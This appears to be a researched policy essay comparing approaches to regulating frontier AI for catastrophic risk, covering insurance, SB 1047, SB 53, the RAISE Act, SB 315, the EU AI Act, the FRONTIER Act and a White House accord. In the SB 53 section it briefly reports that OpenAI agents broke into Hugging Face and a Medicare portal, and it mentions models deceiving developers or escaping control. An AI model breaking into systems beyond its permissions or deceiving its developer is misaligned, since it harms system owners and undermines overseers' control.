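Insurers could in principle make up for some of the weakness of liability by doing part of a regulator's work. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster will charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. According to the Hindustan Times article, insurers often test how likely an AI system is to make errors before they write a policy, which is in effect an informal audit.

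That depends on insurers offering enough cover. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, which is one ten-thousandth of the harm in the worked example. Accurate help given to an attacker might not count as an error. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

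Ordinary business insurance policies are also getting narrower. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes a standard clause, available since January 2026, that excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The clause is optional, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many existing policies still cover losses involving AI. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) calls the market fragmented and identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance. Insurers fear this because their business depends on only a few customers having losses in any one year, and an epidemic would be an extreme case of thousands having them at once.

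Developers might not want full cover even if they could get it. If the developer in the example insured itself for $500 billion, four-fifths of its premium would cover harm that bankruptcy would otherwise let it avoid paying for. Shavell expects firms in this position to buy too little insurance or none. He also warns that if insurers can't observe how careful a customer is, insurance can make the customer less careful.

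Nuclear power once had the same problem. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that no insurer in the 1950s would offer unlimited cover for a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act capped the industry's liability and put public money behind the private insurance. Some people in the AI industry now want a similar government backstop, which by itself would leave developers paying for even less of the harm they might cause. Reactor owners already needed a federal licence to operate when Congress gave them that protection.

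## The policies each side proposes and the laws passed so far

No American AI developer needs a federal licence to release a model. Most sceptics want to keep it that way, while Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release it considers too dangerous. The state laws passed since 2025 fall between these positions. They make the largest developers publish what they do about catastrophic risks, but let each company decide whether to release a model.

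### What sceptics would have the government do

If AI adds little danger and the attack is already a crime, the government's main task is to make sure prosecutors can bring the case. a16z therefore asks Congress to confirm that existing law applies to people who use AI, and to give enforcement agencies more money, staff and technical expertise. The Justice Department would look for gaps in the law, and Congress would fill only the gaps the department found. The firm also wants antitrust exceptions so that AI companies can tell each other about customers who misuse models for cybercrime. There is a good case for extending those exceptions to biological misuse, because one company may see only some of a customer's requests. The reseller that Anthropic caught had been sending the requests Claude refused to a competitor's model, and neither company could see the whole pattern alone.

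The venture capital firm a16z wants Congress to take the lead on how companies build models and the states to police harmful uses. This would require pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Pre-emption doesn't follow from either of the sceptics' claims. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might want a single federal rule because epidemics cross state borders, while someone who thinks the danger is small might still want states to be free to experiment. The effect depends on what replaces the state rules. If Congress replaced them with only the short list of disclosures that a16z accepts, no American law would require a safety plan for a frontier model.

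### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they pass technical tests. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the release. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

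Amodei accepts much of the sceptics' argument for waiting as it applied in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew then, he writes, what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, hoping that the disclosures would later help legislators write narrow rules. He thinks legislators should write those rules now because Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose serious risks to computer security.

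Amodei's evidence is weaker on biology, where he says only that such risks "may soon follow". A sceptic could accept all his claims about cyberattacks and still ask why tests for biological weapons should become compulsory now. His best answer is that testing is how anyone would find out whether a model poses that risk, and developers currently decide how much testing to do.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The proposal exempts small models, but the cost of outside tests would burden a start-up just above the threshold much more than it would Anthropic.

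### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 was closer to Amodei's current proposal than any state law passed since. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March 2024 version of the bill, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to others likely to perform as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", and had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or do comparable harm by other means. The ability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model, so the bill included a form of the marginal-risk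 test.

A developer that could not rule out such a capability had to guard against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. After training, it had to test the model and could not release it while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to check who their customers were.

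A developer that knows of no attacker is usually safe under criminal law, but it could have violated SB 1047 before any attacker existed. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million excluding labour, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. Courts could also have disregarded corporate structures that developers set up to escape liability, which would have helped with Shavell's problem of injurers who can't pay.

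The strongest objection concerned open-weight models. The bill counted dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts retrained a model, so a company that published its weights would have been responsible for changes it could neither see nor prevent. Sceptics said few companies would take that risk. That summer the legislature removed the perjury clause and the proposed new state agency, limited the bill to models costing more than $100 million to train, and required developers to take reasonable care instead of certifying that their models were safe. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and said such rules should come from Congress.

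Governor Newsom gave a different reason when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. His point about small models is a good one in biology, where the most capable design tools cost far less to build than a chatbot. But it supports wider rules, or rules on DNA suppliers, rather than the view that existing law is enough.

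### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after that veto. Since January 2026 the law has required any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns more than $500 million a year to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who warn of dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

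SB 53 goes further than criminal law by making a company liable for breaking its own safety plan or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, even if nobody has misused the model. But it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be, so a developer can comply by writing a weak plan and following it. A developer can also change its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons. Some proponents of new rules regretted that the legislature had dropped a requirement for outside audits from an earlier draft. Business groups complained that the law still singled out companies by their size and that other states would pass slightly different versions.

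The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Loss of control over a model counts only if it injures or kills someone. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows an increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, so OpenAI might not have had to report either break-in to California. A customer's request for a chatbot's help with a weapon isn't an incident under the law, so the company still decides whether to tell the police.

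New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original text would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed the ban and brought most of the act into line with SB 53. Like SB 53, the act adds duties to those in criminal law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Sceptics can cite the two states' different deadlines as an example of the patchwork they warned about, though a company that always reports within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in both. Proponents can fairly say that the governor removed the only provision that could have stopped a release.

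Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, imposes similar transparency duties and, from 2028, an annual independent audit. Criminal law gives outsiders no access to a developer's records until they suspect a crime, so the audit adds to existing law. It also addresses the obvious weakness of SB 53, that a company can say it is following its plan and nobody outside can check. However, an auditor has to pass a company that has followed its plan, even if the plan is poor. Sceptics reasonably worry about the audits' cost, and about their quality, because few people outside the companies have the skills to do them and the companies may hire away those who do.

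Amodei says Anthropic backed all three laws as transparency measures and that they no longer go far enough. None of them requires the kind of independent test he wants before a release or lets a state official forbid the release.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of new models above this threshold have had to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm among the risks to assess. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make the developer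 restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt, though recalling one would leave existing copies in circulation. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Someone who wants stricter rules could object that developers still do most of the assessing themselves. American companies that sell in Europe already have to meet these duties, so a similar American law would cost them less than it otherwise would.

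### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly asked the federal government to override them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). President Trump then signed an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order achieves little unless judges agree with the task force or states give in.

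White House pressure succeeded in stopping an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed the bill, which had provisions for safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee had approved the bill without dissent before it died in the Senate.

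Supporters of pre-emption mainly cite the cost of state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December debate that states could adopt conflicting definitions and that small businesses would suffer most. The CCIA estimates that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But the estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of almost no use in judging laws like SB 53, which apply to a handful of very large companies.

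Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" in a statement printed by Roll Call (2026). He objected that it would make the protections states have already passed the most any state could require. Fiefia agrees with the industry that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes even a three-year freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in the December debate.

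### A bargain in Congress

A June 2026 draft bill by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In exchange for this pre-emption, large developers would have faced federally required independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into smaller bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

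According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act would also let officials block a frontier model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day. An emergency order would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

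That last provision should appeal to sceptics who dislike government power. After the June export order against Anthropic's models, Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the federal government wanted to switch frontier models on and off. The FRONTIER Act would supply some of that process, so it would limit a power the government already claims while also creating a new one. How much it would limit officials depends on whether courts read "imminent" strictly and whether the government could avoid the limit by citing another danger.

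In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the election Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under Trahan's version, companies would still face different rules in different states, which the industry hoped to avoid, so some of its lobbyists might prefer no bill.

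### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers including biological and chemical threats, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

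The accord resembles SB 315 without the penalties. It adds nothing to criminal law, although the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive. Sceptics can cite the accord as evidence that companies will accept audits without a statute. Proponents of legislation can quote its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The promises matter most for the five signatories other than Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and they don't cover developers that didn't sign.

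Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. In November the administration adopted its policy on DNA screening and its rule on remote access to chips. By early December neither the administration nor Congress had imposed a new safety duty on the companies that build frontier models.

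### Doubts about a treaty

Even a strict American law would not bind a developer in China. Lewis says an international agreement on AI and biological weapons would require all parties to see the danger in the same way, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, and to want to deal with it. In August 2026 he found China and Russia unwilling to discuss the risks seriously. He thinks an agreement without China would have little value, but that China might negotiate just to slow the United States down. In earlier talks on conventional arms, he says, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and not its own. He would keep talks on AI and biological weapons out of the United Nations because each additional country makes agreement harder.

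Verification would be harder still, because the same equipment can make medicines or weapons. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. He says the suspected weapons were biological, but American officials said in 1998 that they had found an ingredient of nerve gas. The example still supports his point, because the evidence later looked weak. Software would be harder to inspect than a factory, because a government can copy a model and keep the copy anywhere.

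Lewis's doubts about an arms-control treaty between rival states are persuasive, but they are weaker when applied to cooperation against terrorists, whom Beijing and Moscow have their own reasons to fear. China and Russia both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540 in 2004, which requires every country to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. Governments could agree on similar minimum rules for DNA suppliers without inspecting each other's laboratories or models. Lewis's doubts are also not a reason to oppose a national law, which he thinks can help if it makes American proposals more credible.

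### Which policies need the danger to be large

People who disagree about the danger can still support some of the same policies, because cheap measures need much less justification than expensive ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that if AI is dangerous it adds $10 billion a year in expected losses, and that otherwise it adds none. Published plans and incident reports cost $50 million a year and would prevent a tenth of the losses, or $1 billion. They are worth having if the chance that AI is dangerous is above

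$50 million / $1 billion = 5 percent

Compulsory tests with a power to block releases cost $4 billion a year, mostly through delay, and would prevent $6 billion of losses. They are worth having only if the chance of preventing those losses is above 67 percent. Someone who put that chance at 20 percent would support the reports but oppose the power to block releases.

| Policy | If the danger is small | If the danger is large |
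|---|---|---|
| Enforce present law and fund the agencies | Worth supporting | Worth supporting, but enough only if police can find attackers in time |
| Look for gaps in the law before legislating | Worth supporting | Too slow as the only step |
| Screen orders of synthetic DNA | Worth supporting, since it also stops attackers who don't use AI | Worth supporting |
| Publish safety plans and report incidents (SB 53, RAISE) | Worth supporting for anyone unsure that the danger will stay small | Worth supporting, but weak without outside checks |
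| Annual outside audits (SB 315) | Doubtful, depending on the cost | Worth supporting |
| Compulsory independent tests before release | Hard to justify | Worth supporting |
| Power to block a release | Hard to justify, except to replace looser powers the government already claims | Worth supporting, with limits on its abuse |
| Limits on publishing model weights | Hard to justify | Worth supporting only if similar models aren't already public |
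| Federal pre-emption of state rules on development | Worth supporting for those who want uniform rules | Worth supporting only if Congress puts strong duties in their place |
| Treaty on AI and biological weapons | Hard to justify | Worth attempting, if the parties can verify it |
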